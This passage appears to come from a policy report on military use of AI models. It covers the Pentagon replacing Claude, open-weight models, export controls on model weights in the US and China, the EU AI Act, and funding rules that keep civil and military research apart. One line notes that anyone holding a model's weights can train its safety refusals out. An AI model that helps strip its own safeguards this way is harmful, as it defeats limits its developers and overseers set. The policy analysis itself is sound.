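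Part of the delay was bureaucratic. An expert told Scientific American that changing software at the Pentagon can be "excruciating", and that even installing Microsoft Office takes months. Staff have to detach a model from each system separately, and its replacement must pass security reviews before it can process classified data. Operators who had learned where Claude tends to go wrong also had to learn how a different model behaves.

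Some parts of the military moved away from Claude faster than others. On 20 March, Colonel Arlon Smith of the Marine Corps told Rozouvan and Barton (*US Marine Corps will not be using Claude AI LLMs*) that his service would not use Claude in Maven, citing the department's guidance. Three days earlier, Stanley had said it would take more than a month to begin replacing Anthropic's products in the Iran operations.

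Later accounts mostly agree that Anthropic's software was being replaced, but they leave the end date unclear. MeriTalk reported that Michael put the transition at about two-thirds complete in June, and gave 29 September as the deadline for defence offices and contractors to remove all Anthropic software. On 10 September, Michael told Vincent and other reporters that the work was 90% complete and that the Maven part had moved months earlier. The 180 days allowed in March had already run out by then. On 11 October, Sankar said of Claude, "It's already been replaced", and added that the change had had no operational impact.

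If Stanley and Michael were both right, Maven switched models between mid-April and the summer, so Claude remained in use for at least the first six weeks of the war. It is unconfirmed whether the last tenth of the work moved on time. Sankar was well placed to know about Palantir's own platform, but less so about the rest of the department. He also had a business interest in the subject, since he credited Palantir's commercial growth to customers' ability to switch models.

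A "replaced" model has not necessarily been deleted, because a copy can stay on a server after users move to another model. Anthropic cannot inspect the classified systems, so it has to take the department's word that the copies are gone. It also had to rely on the department's account of how people were using them.

### Open weights

Sankar said that the department's new mix included open-weight models such as Nvidia's Nemotron, alongside models from xAI, OpenAI and Google. Open-weight models remove most of the grounds for the department's dispute with Anthropic, because the department can run them on its own computers, choose its own filters or none, train them further on secret data, and keep them as long as it likes. Analysts can try new uses without the developer's approval. Trained refusals are a weak limit, because a user with the parameters can train them out.

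Armies the developer never meant to help have the same freedom. Reuters reported in 2024 that researchers linked to China's army had built a chatbot, ChatBIT, on an older Llama model and trained it further on about 100,000 records of military dialogue. Meta could call the project unauthorised but could do little else. The researchers had no account for Meta to close, and removing Llama from its website would not have affected copies already downloaded. Newer Llama releases made no difference either, because the researchers could keep using the old one.

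Reuters learned of ChatBIT because its creators described it in academic papers. Such papers are a poor way to detect military use, since a unit with a working operational system has good reason to keep it secret. The papers document research and do not establish that Chinese forces used ChatBIT on real missions.

Chinese developers have since had less need of American models. Reuters reported in October 2025 that Norinco, a state-owned arms maker, had unveiled a combat-support vehicle that ran on a model from DeepSeek, a Chinese company that publishes its models' parameters. The unveiling does not show that the vehicle is in service, but because it used a DeepSeek model, an American company's licence would not have applied to it. Only government export rules could apply more widely than a licence, and they are difficult to apply to a file that is already public.

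Contracts can restore a little of the control that a developer loses by releasing open weights. In the Pentagon's drone swarm contest, OpenAI knew which companies were using its open-source technology and could refuse to help them install it. But it would probably learn of a violation only if one of them reported it.

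## Where export control law ends the research exemption

Export control law requires a licence before certain goods, software and technical know-how may go to foreign countries or foreign people. It applies to anyone who handles the item, whereas a developer's terms bind only the customers who accept them. American export law has also explicitly exempted research since the 1980s, which AI companies' usage policies mostly do not.

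The United States has two main sets of export control rules. The State Department runs the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), which cover weapons and related technical data. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which cover dual-use items. Under both, showing controlled know-how to a foreign student in an American laboratory can count as an export. Without a research exemption, a professor might need a licence to hold a group meeting that includes foreign students.

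### The 1985 directive

President Ronald Reagan signed National Security Decision Directive 189 (NSDD-189), *National Policy on the Transfer of Scientific, Technical and Engineering Information*, on 21 September 1985. Officials worried that the Soviet Union was building weapons with American technology. A National Academy of Sciences study, chaired by Dale Corson of Cornell University, had concluded that the losses of technology were real but that universities and open science had contributed little to them.

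The directive covers federally funded work at colleges, universities and laboratories. It defines fundamental research as "basic and applied research in science and engineering" whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share broadly. This excludes proprietary research and "industrial development, design, production, and product utilization", whose results are ordinarily restricted for commercial or security reasons. Defence funding doesn't disqualify a project from counting as fundamental research. An agency that wants to keep results secret must classify them, and it should decide before awarding the grant whether classification is necessary.

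The directive's last sentence forbids other restrictions on unclassified fundamental research "except as provided in applicable U.S. Statutes". This exception is large because export controls rest on statutes. An early commentary, *Continuing debate over science and secrecy*, reported that academics were relieved by the directive but argued that it and its cover memorandum left the administration a loophole.

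Condoleezza Rice, then national security adviser, confirmed in 2001 that the directive remained in force, and Stanford University's *Fundamental Research* (2021, updated 2025) still uses the directive's definition of the term.

The Defense Department tied the idea of fundamental research to its budget activities. Its memo *Contracted Fundamental Research* (2008) sent the directive to the military departments again and referred them to a 1987 instruction on presenting scientific papers. That instruction counts 6.1 work as fundamental whoever performs it, and 6.2 work as fundamental if a university performs it on campus. The exception is the rare 6.2 project that is likely to reveal how a military system performs, if the contract records the restriction. The source of the money therefore helps to identify fundamental research, but only as a presumption, which does not cover work funded from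 6.3 onwards.

### What ends the exclusion

Under the current dual-use rule, section 734.8 of the EAR (BIS, *“Technology” or “software” that arises during, or results from, fundamental research*), anything that comes out of fundamental research and "is intended to be published" is not subject to the EAR. The intention to publish is enough, and according to BIS's *Deemed Exports FAQs*, it doesn't matter whether a journal ever accepts the paper.

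The wording of section 734.8 dates from 2016 and no longer follows the directive in contrasting fundamental research with development, production and product use. Fundamental research now means research in science, engineering or mathematics whose results researchers ordinarily publish, and on which they "have not accepted restrictions for proprietary or national security reasons". Moving into development therefore ends the exclusion only if the results would not ordinarily be published or the researchers accept such restrictions. Engineers preparing a product for production rarely have permission to publish what they learn, so the old and new definitions usually give the same answer. They could differ for software that a team develops openly from start to finish.

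Accepting limits on publication is the most important way research loses the exclusion. A sponsor may still briefly delay a paper to protect a patent, or check that the paper doesn't reveal the sponsor's own confidential information. The exclusion ends if a government sponsor can refuse permission to publish, or if it bars foreigners from the project. A general reminder that the government might classify the work later isn't enough to end it. Results qualify again once every restriction has expired.

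A researcher, university or company can also end the exclusion by deciding to keep a result proprietary. The weights of closed AI models, for example, are subject to the EAR because the developer keeps them secret, although that alone doesn't mean every export needs a licence.

The exclusion covers research results, but *Fundamental Research*, guidance from SLAC, the national accelerator laboratory at Stanford, warns that it doesn't cover controlled technology used to produce them. A physicist may be free to publish measurements but still need a licence to show a foreign colleague the detector's manual.

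The arms rules have a narrower exemption. ITAR section 120.34 covers fundamental research at accredited American universities, so a company laboratory can't rely on it. Oklahoma State University quotes the two conditions that end the exemption, and defence funding alone again meets neither. The exemption ends if the researchers accept restrictions on publishing, or if the government funds the work and "specific access and dissemination controls" apply to the results.

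University researchers can be imprisoned for breaking export control law. J. Reece Roth, a plasma physicist at the University of Tennessee, worked on an Air Force project to control the flight of drones with plasma devices on their wings. He gave a Chinese and an Iranian graduate student access to controlled data and took some of it to China. A jury convicted him in 2008, a judge sentenced him to four years in prison, and a federal appeals court upheld the conviction in 2011. Although he was a professor working with his own students, the project was developing military hardware under restrictions he had accepted.

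### Who receives an item, and for what

Some export controls also depend on the recipient. Under section 744.21 of the EAR, exporters need a licence to send certain items to China and several other countries if they know that the item is for a "military end use" or a "military end user". Military end users include armed forces, national police, intelligence organisations and anybody whose work supports a military end use. BIS also keeps an Entity List of organisations that exporters need a licence to supply, including several Chinese universities with close ties to the armed forces.

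These controls make no exception for research. The definition of military end use includes supporting the development of a military item as well as its operation and repair, so the controls cover a foreign laboratory designing a missile just as they cover the unit that fires it. American export law distinguishes research from use only in its rules on what information may be exported freely, not in its rules on who may receive a controlled item.

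Most end-use controls cover only items that are subject to the EAR, and published research is not. An American university therefore needs no licence to post a paper, even if a Chinese military institute then downloads it. BIS can still act against an American who helps the institute apply the research, because section 744.6 separately bars Americans from supporting certain weapons programmes and foreign military intelligence bodies, even where no controlled item changes hands.

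Governments have recently relied more on controls of this type. In November 2026 BIS imposed a licence requirement on advanced chips in data centres that provide "significant" computing power to companies based in China or another country under a US arms embargo. The law firm summary *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (Morrison Foerster, 2026) calls this an end-use control, but it depends on where the customer is headquartered. A Chinese company renting the chips to study protein folding would count towards the requirement just as one building a drone would. BIS (2026) said it aimed to stop companies from using remote computing to get around limits on shipping the chips.

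China uses such controls too. In December 2024 it banned exports of dual-use items to American military users or for military purposes. According to Caixin's *Tech Brief (Nov. 10)* (2025), the commerce ministry later suspended a different clause of the same announcement, on gallium, germanium and other materials, until 27 November 2026.

### Encryption, where publication defeated control

The US government once treated strong encryption as a weapon. In 1992 Daniel Bernstein, a mathematics graduate student at the University of California, Berkeley, asked the State Department whether he could publish an encryption program called Snuffle. Officials told him it was a munition and he would need a licence. He sued in 1995, with help from the Electronic Frontier Foundation.

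Judge Marilyn Hall Patel ruled in 1996 that computer source code is speech under the First Amendment, and that the licensing scheme was an unconstitutional prior restraint, one that let officials block speech before anyone heard it. At the end of that year, the government moved most encryption from the arms list to the Commerce Department. The new rules let anyone mail a printed book of source code abroad but required a licence to post the same code on the internet. Patel ruled against these rules too, and in May 1999 a panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, upheld her ruling two to one.

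Bernstein's victory became harder to cite when the Ninth Circuit withdrew the panel's opinion in September 1999 so that more judges could rehear the case. Before they could, in January 2000, the Commerce Department began letting people publish encryption source code without a licence if they notified the government. The case went back to the lower court, and the Ninth Circuit never issued a final ruling on whether the controls were constitutional.

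Litigation was only one reason for the change. Phil Zimmermann's encryption program PGP had been spreading around the world since 1991, and MIT Press had printed its source code as a book. American software firms complained that foreign competitors could sell strong encryption while they could not. Even apart from First Amendment objections, the controls were hard to defend because they did not stop foreign armies or firms from getting the technology.

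Published encryption still gets special treatment. The Code of Federal Regulations (2018) keeps it under the EAR unless the source code is publicly available and meets further criteria in another section. In 2021, BIS dropped most of the notification requirement but kept it for non-standard cryptography. An encryption researcher can now publish with little trouble, but that freedom depends on a regulation the government could amend.

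Publication does not always end export control. Under a provision added in 2020 and included in the Code of Federal Regulations (2024), files ready to make a firearm on a 3D printer or a computer-controlled machine remain subject to the EAR even after someone posts them online. The government chose to keep control of these files, although it freed encryption code. It could write a similar exception for dangerous AI models, though this would be harder to enforce against copies already on foreign computers.

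### American rules on model weights

The first general American control on model weights came in January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration. BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* required licences to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 computational operations, with exceptions for companies based in the United States and some close allies. It exempted open-weight models because BIS judged that, for the time being, the benefits of publishing them outweighed the risks.

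The exemption also affected unpublished models. A closed model above the threshold would not need a licence if it was weaker than the best open one, so a company that published a powerful model could free its competitors' weaker ones from control. BIS had in effect accepted the lesson of the encryption dispute, that restricting something makes little sense when people can download a better version.

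The rule did not treat military research separately. A company's closed model needed a licence because of the model's size and the recipient's location, whether the recipient wanted it for a physics course or a missile programme.

The rule never had much effect. On 13 May 2025, two days before most companies had to start complying, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and told enforcement officials not to apply it.

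A year later, in June 2026, *Anthropic suspends top AI models after U.S. export control order* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that the government had imposed export controls on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on national security grounds, and that Anthropic would disable both models for all its customers. That response suggests that the order covered use of the models over the internet as well as copies of the weights. The Commerce Department lifted the restrictions on 30 June after a review, according to *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (Miller, 2026).

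The US government is not enforcing a general threshold for model weights, but it has shown that it can restrict a particular model within days, as long as the model is closed.

The First Amendment argument for publishing weights is probably weaker than Bernstein's was. The 1999 panel stressed that cryptographers read and write source code to exchange ideas, and it declined to extend its reasoning to all software. People don't read weights to follow an argument, as they do source code. A researcher could reply that other scientists study weights directly and need them to check published results. This is true, but no court has yet had to decide the question.

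### China's October 2026 draft

On 16 October 2026, China's commerce and science ministries proposed adding 23 AI technologies to their list of banned and restricted exports. The commerce ministry's announcement (商务部, 2026) excludes technology already in the public domain through open-source release, academic papers or similar means. This exemption resembles the American rule on published information, but it applies whether or not the work was research.

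The draft has two tiers. It would ban exports of core technology for AI agents that serve national defence, critical infrastructure or core government work, and for models trained on the most sensitive national data, according to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026). Other technology would need a licence. The magazine writer 荣 (2026), in *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球*, lists three tests for restricted models, any one of which is enough:

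- at least 10^26 operations, the threshold in the abandoned American rule
- at least two trillion parameters
- a place among the world's ten most capable models

Whether a model's weights are public matters a great deal under these tests. According to 荣, Baidu's closed ERNIE 5.0 has more than two trillion parameters and would need a licence. DeepSeek-V4-Pro ranks in the global top ten, but its weights are already public under a permissive licence, so the controls would have no practical effect on it.

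A developer would need a licence to open-source a new model that contains restricted technology, but the ministry promises automatic approval, as it does for joint research that uses foreign resources. Xinhua, the state news agency, reported that the ministry's test for other cases is whether restricted technology moves from China to another country. Installing a restricted model on a foreign customer's servers counts as an export, but letting the customer use it through an app or API does not.

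A foreign army could therefore use a restricted Chinese model remotely without triggering this list, but a foreign university would need a licence to obtain its own copy. The draft's controls are evidently aimed more at preventing the loss of the technology than at restricting what foreigners do with its output, except for tools such as software that writes malicious code.

The consultation closed on 15 November. Until a final list takes effect, China's Ministry of Commerce (商务部) requires exporters to register transfers of the listed technologies in advance, including sales of ownership, licences for foreign use and changes that put the owner under foreign control. 荣 links such changes of control to Manus, an AI agent company that moved from China to Singapore and agreed to be sold to Meta. Chinese regulators blocked the sale in April 2026. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports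 amid US rivalry* (2026) notes that the draft could let companies such as DeepSeek and Alibaba keep expanding abroad while giving Beijing more oversight.

### The European Union's AI Act

The AI Act is a product safety law and does not control exports, but it also has to define the limits of research and military work. Its first chapters, including the scope provisions, have applied since February 2025, and other obligations start in later stages.

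Article 2 of the Act contains three relevant exclusions. The first covers systems placed on the market or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes", whoever supplies or uses them. The second covers models and systems developed and put into service solely for scientific research. The third covers research, testing and development before a system is placed on the market or put into service, but not testing in real-world conditions.

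The military exclusion depends on a system's purpose, so whether it applies can change during the system's life. The Act's recitals, explanatory paragraphs that help courts interpret it, describe how this works. If a defence ministry lends a military system to the police, even temporarily, the Act applies to that use and the police must comply. The Act also covers systems sold for both military and civilian purposes. If an army uses a civilian product solely for defence, the Act does not cover that use.

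An obvious objection to the Act is that it excludes the uses with the gravest consequences. The recitals justify the exclusion partly on the grounds that member states are responsible for national security and that international law is a better framework for military AI. The exclusion means that a defence-funded project in Europe can go from research to battlefield use without ever coming under the Act.

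The EU's dual-use regulation doesn't control technology in the public domain or "basic scientific research", which it defines as work done mainly to gain new knowledge and "not primarily directed towards a specific practical aim". Applied research on a better radio wouldn't count as basic research even if the engineers planned to publish all of it, but the papers they published would still be exempt as public-domain technology.

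### A published model, tuned on secret data

The hypothetical speech translation model introduced at the start shows how these rules differ. In this example, the university group publishes the model's weights, and a contractor later trains a copy on classified phone intercepts for the army. In each column of the table, the university, the contractor and the army are all from the jurisdiction named.

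| Step | US export rules | China's draft | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| University trains the model on a defence grant | Excluded while the team is free to publish | No export, so no control | Excluded as research |
| Team posts the weights online | Outside the EAR once published | Automatic licence if the model passes a threshold, then no control | May apply if the release is a commercial activity |
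| Contractor tunes a copy on intercepts | The tuned copy is controlled, the original is not | Tuned copy probably on the banned list | Excluded if the purpose is solely military or national security |
| Army analysts use the copy on a mission | No export, so no control | No export, so no control | Excluded |
| Police borrow the copy | No export, so no control | No export, so no control | Applies |

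In the first step, a Chinese doctoral student could join the American group without an export licence for the results. That would change if the Air Force demanded the right to approve papers, even if the team's daily work stayed the same. If the group used controlled equipment, the student might need a licence to work with it.

The second step ends American control over the original model. Foreign armies can download it, as researchers linked to the Chinese military did with Llama, and the contractor's later work has no effect on their copies.

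Export law most clearly ends the research exemption at the third step, when the model is tuned on classified data. That data can leave traces in the model's weights, so the government will probably classify the tuned weights, which is the method of control that NSDD-189 prescribed. They may also fall under ITAR as software for intelligence collection. The contractor could not avoid export controls by posting the weights online, because the EAR's exemption for published material covers only unclassified material. The student who helped build the original model may still work on it but can't see the tuned copy.

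Using the model on a real mission for the first time triggers neither export regime. An American analyst running an American model for the American army has exported nothing. A licence question would arise only if the army wanted to share the tuned copy with an ally. Export control can separate open work from secret work and friendly recipients from hostile ones, but a country's own armed forces may move from a trial to an operation without new export permission.

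### What a usage policy could copy

Of the conditions in export control law, freedom to publish is the easiest for AI developers to copy. A developer could allow defence-funded research on subjects that its policy otherwise restricts if the researchers can publish without the sponsor's approval and the work is unclassified. Staff could check this by reading the grant before the project starts. American defence contracts can already record a contracting officer's written determination that a project is fundamental research.

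Such a rule would have given sensible answers in several of the cases described earlier. DARPA's cybersecurity contest would have passed because it required the finalists to release their systems as open source. Google's Maven work would have failed because the contract was secret. The prototype agreements of 2025 would also have failed because they promised the companies sensitive military data. Anthropic's public policy now turns away the student with a small air force grant who wants help simulating a missile seeker. Under this rule, the student could go ahead if the results were publishable.

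The rule would allow some work that a developer might still want to refuse. Scientists can publish results that help people make weapons, and any army can then read them. A developer could reasonably keep a flat ban on subjects such as biological weapons, where publishing the results is itself dangerous.

Companies can copy end-user controls too, and OpenAI's requirement that national security customers get approval is close to one. The EAR also has a useful standard of knowledge. An exporter "knows" something if it is aware of a high probability that it is true, and it can't avoid knowledge by deliberately ignoring warning signs. A developer could apply the same standard to integrators and refuse to sell to a contractor whose other business makes it obvious where the product will end up. But an end-user rule treats an army's laboratory and its artillery alike, so it needs another condition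 to exempt research. Some public funders achieve a similar effect by restricting research grants to civil purposes.

A change-of-purpose clause modelled on the AI Act would also be practical. A research permission could lapse when the customer puts the model into service for another purpose, and the customer would have to tell the developer beforehand. The clause would depend on the customer's honesty on a classified network, where the developer may see nothing. A threshold of 10^26 operations is much easier to check, since a developer knows how much computing it used, but it measures the model's scale and doesn't help distinguish a researcher from a targeting officer.

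Companies can't copy classification, because only governments can make it a crime to disclose a result. They also can't make their restrictions follow an item from one owner to the next, as export controls do. Someone who receives controlled technology third-hand may still need a licence to pass it on, but a person who downloads a leaked model has no contract with its developer. A customer that breaks a usage policy can lose its account, whereas Roth went to prison for violating export controls.

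## Funding rules that tried to keep civil and military research apart

Usage policies and export rules mostly apply once somebody has a technology to pass on. A funder can act earlier by refusing to pay for the work. In 1969 the US Congress tried to stop the Pentagon from funding research with no military purpose. The European Union's research programme, Horizon Europe, has paid only for civil projects. Many German universities have adopted civil clauses, which commit their researchers to peaceful work whoever pays for it.

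The table compares how the three rules work, using the University of Kassel's former clause as the German example.

| Rule | What is checked | When | What binds the result afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mansfield Amendment, 1969 | Whether the project relates directly to a military function | Before the Pentagon pays | Nothing |
| Horizon Europe, 2021 to 2027 | Whether the project's aims are exclusively civil | At application, and in reviews during the project | Nothing that stops an army from using it |
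| Kassel's civil clause, 2013 to 2026 | Whether the research has a civil purpose | The clause set no time | Nothing |

### The Mansfield Amendment

Mike Mansfield, the Democratic leader in the US Senate, thought the Pentagon was paying for too much university science that civilian agencies ought to fund. *Public Law 91-121* (1969), which authorised military research spending for fiscal year 1970, put his view into law. Section 203 barred the Pentagon from using the money for any project without "a direct and apparent relationship to a specific military function or operation".

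Section 203 restricted work that was too far from combat, so a missile seeker passed easily but basic research was much harder to justify. Today's AI company policies, by contrast, restrict work that is too close to combat.

The strict wording applied to only one year's funding. In 1970 Congress relaxed it to require only that a project have, "in the opinion of the Secretary of Defense, a potential relationship" to a military function. Almost any scientific research could meet that test, and the Secretary, who now judged whether a project met it, headed the department that wanted to fund the work.

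Some research did move to a civilian agency. In 1972 the National Science Foundation took over the university materials science laboratories that the Pentagon's Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA, renamed DARPA that year) had supported. But ARPA kept its computing programme. It was then the main American funder of AI, largely through loosely specified grants to MIT, Stanford and Carnegie Mellon. It had switched on the ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet, a few weeks before the amendment became law, and it went on expanding the network.

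Researchers could easily satisfy the rule by relabelling their work. Someone working on machine vision could mention reconnaissance photographs in the proposal and then do the same work as before. In 1971 a group at Stanford compared researchers' descriptions of their Pentagon-funded projects with the Pentagon's own. The researchers tended to describe scientific questions, and the Pentagon described military applications. Both descriptions could be accurate, since research on radio waves in the upper atmosphere can be about physics and about submarine communications, so a rule that depends on descriptions will rarely stop a project that both the researchers and the Pentagon want.

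The timing of the amendment fits poorly with the claim, common in histories of AI, that it caused the collapse in funding in the mid-1970s. Its strict wording had expired years before the worst cuts, which came around 1974. Other causes included disappointing results and ARPA managers who wanted measurable progress. Britain, which had no such law, cut its AI funding heavily after a critical government-commissioned report in 1973.

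The amendment probably mattered more through the habits it encouraged. ARPA's managers had learned that Congress might ask what a project was for, and they moved towards programmes with stated goals. In 1971 the agency began a five-year programme to build a system that could understand connected speech with a vocabulary of about 1,000 words, which was easier to defend than an open-ended grant for studying language would have been.

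Section 203 placed no restrictions on results. When a project moved to a civilian agency such as the National Science Foundation, that agency chose the topic, but the armed forces could still read and use the findings.

### Horizon Europe's civil-only rule

Horizon Europe is the EU's main research programme, with a budget of roughly €95 billion for 2021 to 2027. Its founding regulation requires the research it funds to have an "exclusive focus on civil applications". The EU funds defence research separately through the European Defence Fund, which received nearly €8 billion for the same period.

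Applicants to Horizon Europe declare in the application form that their project meets the civil-only condition. They also complete self-assessments on ethics and security, and the Commission can ask specialists to review proposals that raise concerns. It can review a project while it is running and cut the grant if the work breaks the rules.

These checks concern the project's aims. Under the Commission's guidance, a team may develop a general technology that also has military uses, and an arms company or military laboratory may take part, as long as the project pursues a civil goal. The rule has the same weakness as section 203, since reviewers judge a description that the applicant writes. A group working on drones that find people in rubble can honestly declare a civil aim even if every member knows an army would like the software.

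After the grant ends, the researchers own their results and must try to exploit them, which can include selling them. Some projects need the Commission's consent to transfer results to companies outside the EU and its partner countries. But the civil-only rule does not prevent a French company from selling a Horizon-funded detector to the French army the following year.

The Defence Fund is stricter in one respect, because it limits what a funded system can do. It cannot pay for lethal autonomous weapons that leave no possibility of meaningful human control over strikes on people, apart from some defensive systems. Horizon Europe did not need such a limit because it excluded military aims altogether. But a weapons maker using its own money could build a published Horizon-funded vision model into a weapon that the Defence Fund could not have funded.

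In January 2024 the Commission published a white paper with three options for supporting dual-use research. The Commission could keep the existing rules and make better use of them, remove the civil-only condition from selected parts of the next programme, or create a new fund specifically for dual-use technology. Many university associations preferred the first option, fearing that military aims would bring secrecy and make international cooperation harder.

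The Commission chose something close to the second. Its July 2025 proposal for the 2028 to 2034 programme would let the Accelerator, a European Innovation Council scheme that backs start-ups and small companies, fund dual-use and defence-focused projects. The Accelerator is at the commercial end of the programme, where companies already have a product in mind. The case for changing the rule is probably strongest there, because a start-up that plans to sell the same drone to fire brigades and infantry can't honestly sign a civil-only declaration. But these companies are also the closest to selling something that troops will use.

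EU research ministers supported the change on 30 September 2025, but only "in a limited and reasoned way" (Agence Europe, *European ministers in favour of implementing dual-use projects in Horizon Europe programme*). Two weeks later, members of the European Parliament's industry and research committee raised concerns about dual use when the research commissioner presented the plan (Agence Europe, *MEPs express concerns about simplification and governance of ‘Horizon Europe’ 2028-2034 proposal*). The ministers debated the programme again in December, February and May, and the topics included dual use, security and defence (Council of the EU, 2026).

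The Council, which represents the governments, agreed a partial position on the next Horizon Europe in June 2026. According to Science Business' *Partial agreement on the next Horizon Europe sets Council on collision course*, the European Innovation Council could fund defence projects, but their share of the budget would be capped. ERA Portal Austria (2026) described the change as support for dual-use and "limited defence-related applications". The overall sum had not been settled, and a preliminary proposal would have cut the Commission's €175 billion for research and innovation to €167.9 billion.

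In an added statement, the Republic of Austria (2026) supported opening Horizon Europe to dual-use research but regretted that the programme would pay for research "with an exclusive focus on military applications". It wanted the planned European Competitiveness Fund to pay for that research instead. Austria's version would keep purely military work out of the research programme but drop the claim that reviewers can separate dual-use work from civil work.

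The June text is a negotiating position, and the new rules also need the Parliament's agreement. Officials hoped to settle the EU's long-term budget by the end of 2026. The civil-only rule still applies to grants under the current programme.

### The civil clauses of German universities

The University of Bremen adopted the first German civil clause in 1986. Goessner (2025), a critic of closer ties between universities and the armed forces, wrote that about 70 universities and colleges had such clauses. Some clauses exist only in a university's own charter, while others are backed by state law.

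Kassel's clause dated from 2013 and began as a student initiative. It committed research, development and teaching exclusively to peaceful goals, and stated that they should serve civil purposes. In particular, the development and optimisation of technical systems had to be "oriented towards civil use". The clause was broader than Horizon Europe's condition because it covered all research at the university, including work paid for by a company or a ministry.

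The penalty was much narrower. Researchers whose project broke the clause would receive no additional university money, according to *Für eine starke Zivilklausel an der Uni Kassel*, by Zivile Universität Kassel, the staff campaign that defended the clause. A group with a generous outside sponsor could manage without that money. The campaigners wanted something stronger, an elected ethics commission with its own budget and the power to make decisions that bind the university.

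Evidence on compliance is thin and mostly consists of public disputes. Böhm (2026), in *Zeitenwende an Bremer Hochschulen*, reports that Bremen's clause was voluntary until repeated arguments over work with the arms industry led the state to write the requirement into its higher education law in 2015. The arguments suggest that the voluntary clause did not keep such cooperation out, though it gave opponents grounds to object. Projects that researchers never proposed because of a clause leave no record, so a count of violations would miss much of its effect.

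Political support for civil clauses has weakened since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. At Kassel, the university senate voted to change its clause in June 2026. Protests delayed the required second vote until 4 November, when the senate approved the change, as dpa-AFX's *Uni Kassel ändert Zivilklausel* (2026) reported. In a student vote, 82% had backed keeping the old text. Students hold three of the senate's 17 seats, and professors hold nine.

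The new wording commits the university to preserving peace, avoiding war and strengthening democracy, but it no longer explicitly rules out military research, as Hog (2026) noted in *Zivilklauseln unter Druck*. It expects researchers to be aware of how difficult it is to separate the civil and possible military uses of their work. The university promises to support them through an "orderly procedure", which could mean a real review or very little.

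Stephan Theobald, the senate's spokesman, explained his vote in Universität Kassel's podcast episode *Zivilklausel*. He is a hydraulic engineer who has never done arms research and does not intend to. He argued that people had read the old clause as a ban, although Germany's constitution protects academic freedom and a university charter can only appeal to researchers' conscience. He also cited dual use, saying that a thermal camera on a drone can find people lost in a forest or soldiers to attack, and that what matters is how somebody uses it later.

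Bremen may also abolish its clause. On 3 December 2026 the centre-right CDU and the liberal FDP announced that they wanted to abolish it and would go to court over it. Böhm reports that Henrike Müller, the Green politician who proposed writing the clause into law, now runs the state's science ministry and also wants it abolished.

Bavaria went furthest against civil clauses, forbidding them in its higher education law from 1 August 2024 even though none of its universities had one. The law also allows research results to be used for the military purposes of Germany and its NATO allies. *Bayerns Weg zur Förderung der Bundeswehr* (2025), an essay on the legal site Verfassungsblog, argued that the law undermined the constitutional separation of civil and military spheres and that the state may have lacked the power to pass it.

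A trade union and many other applicants challenged the law. In March 2026 Bavaria's constitutional court struck down the universities' duty to cooperate with the armed forces whenever the science ministry declared it necessary for national security. The court held that only the federal parliament can legislate on defence. It left in place a sentence saying that universities "should" cooperate.

The ban on civil clauses also stands, but the court did not settle every argument against it. In its *Entscheidung des Bayerischen Verfassungsgerichtshofs vom 3. März 2026* (2026), it found that part of the complaint inadmissible. It reasoned that the ban protects individual researchers, who remain free to refuse military work. Only a university or faculty could bring a complaint about a university's right to govern itself, and none had joined the case.

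The court also read the sentence on military use narrowly. In its view, the sentence only stops a university from using a civil clause to prevent the rights holder from putting results to military use. It does not let the armed forces use other people's findings without permission. Unlike most of these funding and university rules, the sentence deals with what happens after the research is finished, and its purpose is to keep military use open.

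### Choosing the questions

Supporters of civil-only rules have a good reply to the objection that nobody can control what happens to a discovery. *Zivilklausel Uni Kassel* (Zivile Uni Kassel, 2026) quotes Stefan Stache, a trade union representative in the senate, who accepted that armies have always been able to use civil goods. He argued that the purpose of research and teaching is what matters, and that it is quite possible to tell civil purposes from military ones.

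This answers part of Theobald's point about the thermal camera. The finished sensor may be the same, but a team that wants to find lost hikers would collect images of people lying still in woodland and tolerate false alarms, because a wasted walk does little harm. A team working for an artillery unit would study camouflage and vehicles. After five years the two groups would know different things and have trained different students.

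The speech translation model described earlier shows the same effect. The university group might have collected recordings of doctors talking with migrants if a civil programme had funded it, or of noisy radio traffic in a language spoken near a conflict if the army had. An intelligence agency could still adapt the medical version, but it would have to gather the recordings and do the adaptation itself, which takes time and money.

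The delay is getting shorter as general-purpose models improve, so a funder's choice of topic has less influence on what the military can use. Companies develop most of these models with private money, so neither Horizon Europe's rule nor a civil clause applies. Public funders still have considerable influence over smaller projects that companies neglect, such as collecting speech in languages with few paying customers.

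A civil-only rule can also keep university scientists from doing work that many of them would support, such as clearing mines or testing whether a military system makes dangerous mistakes. Under Kassel's old text, a researcher who wanted to measure how often a targeting model confuses ambulances with troop carriers would have had to argue that the study served a civil purpose.
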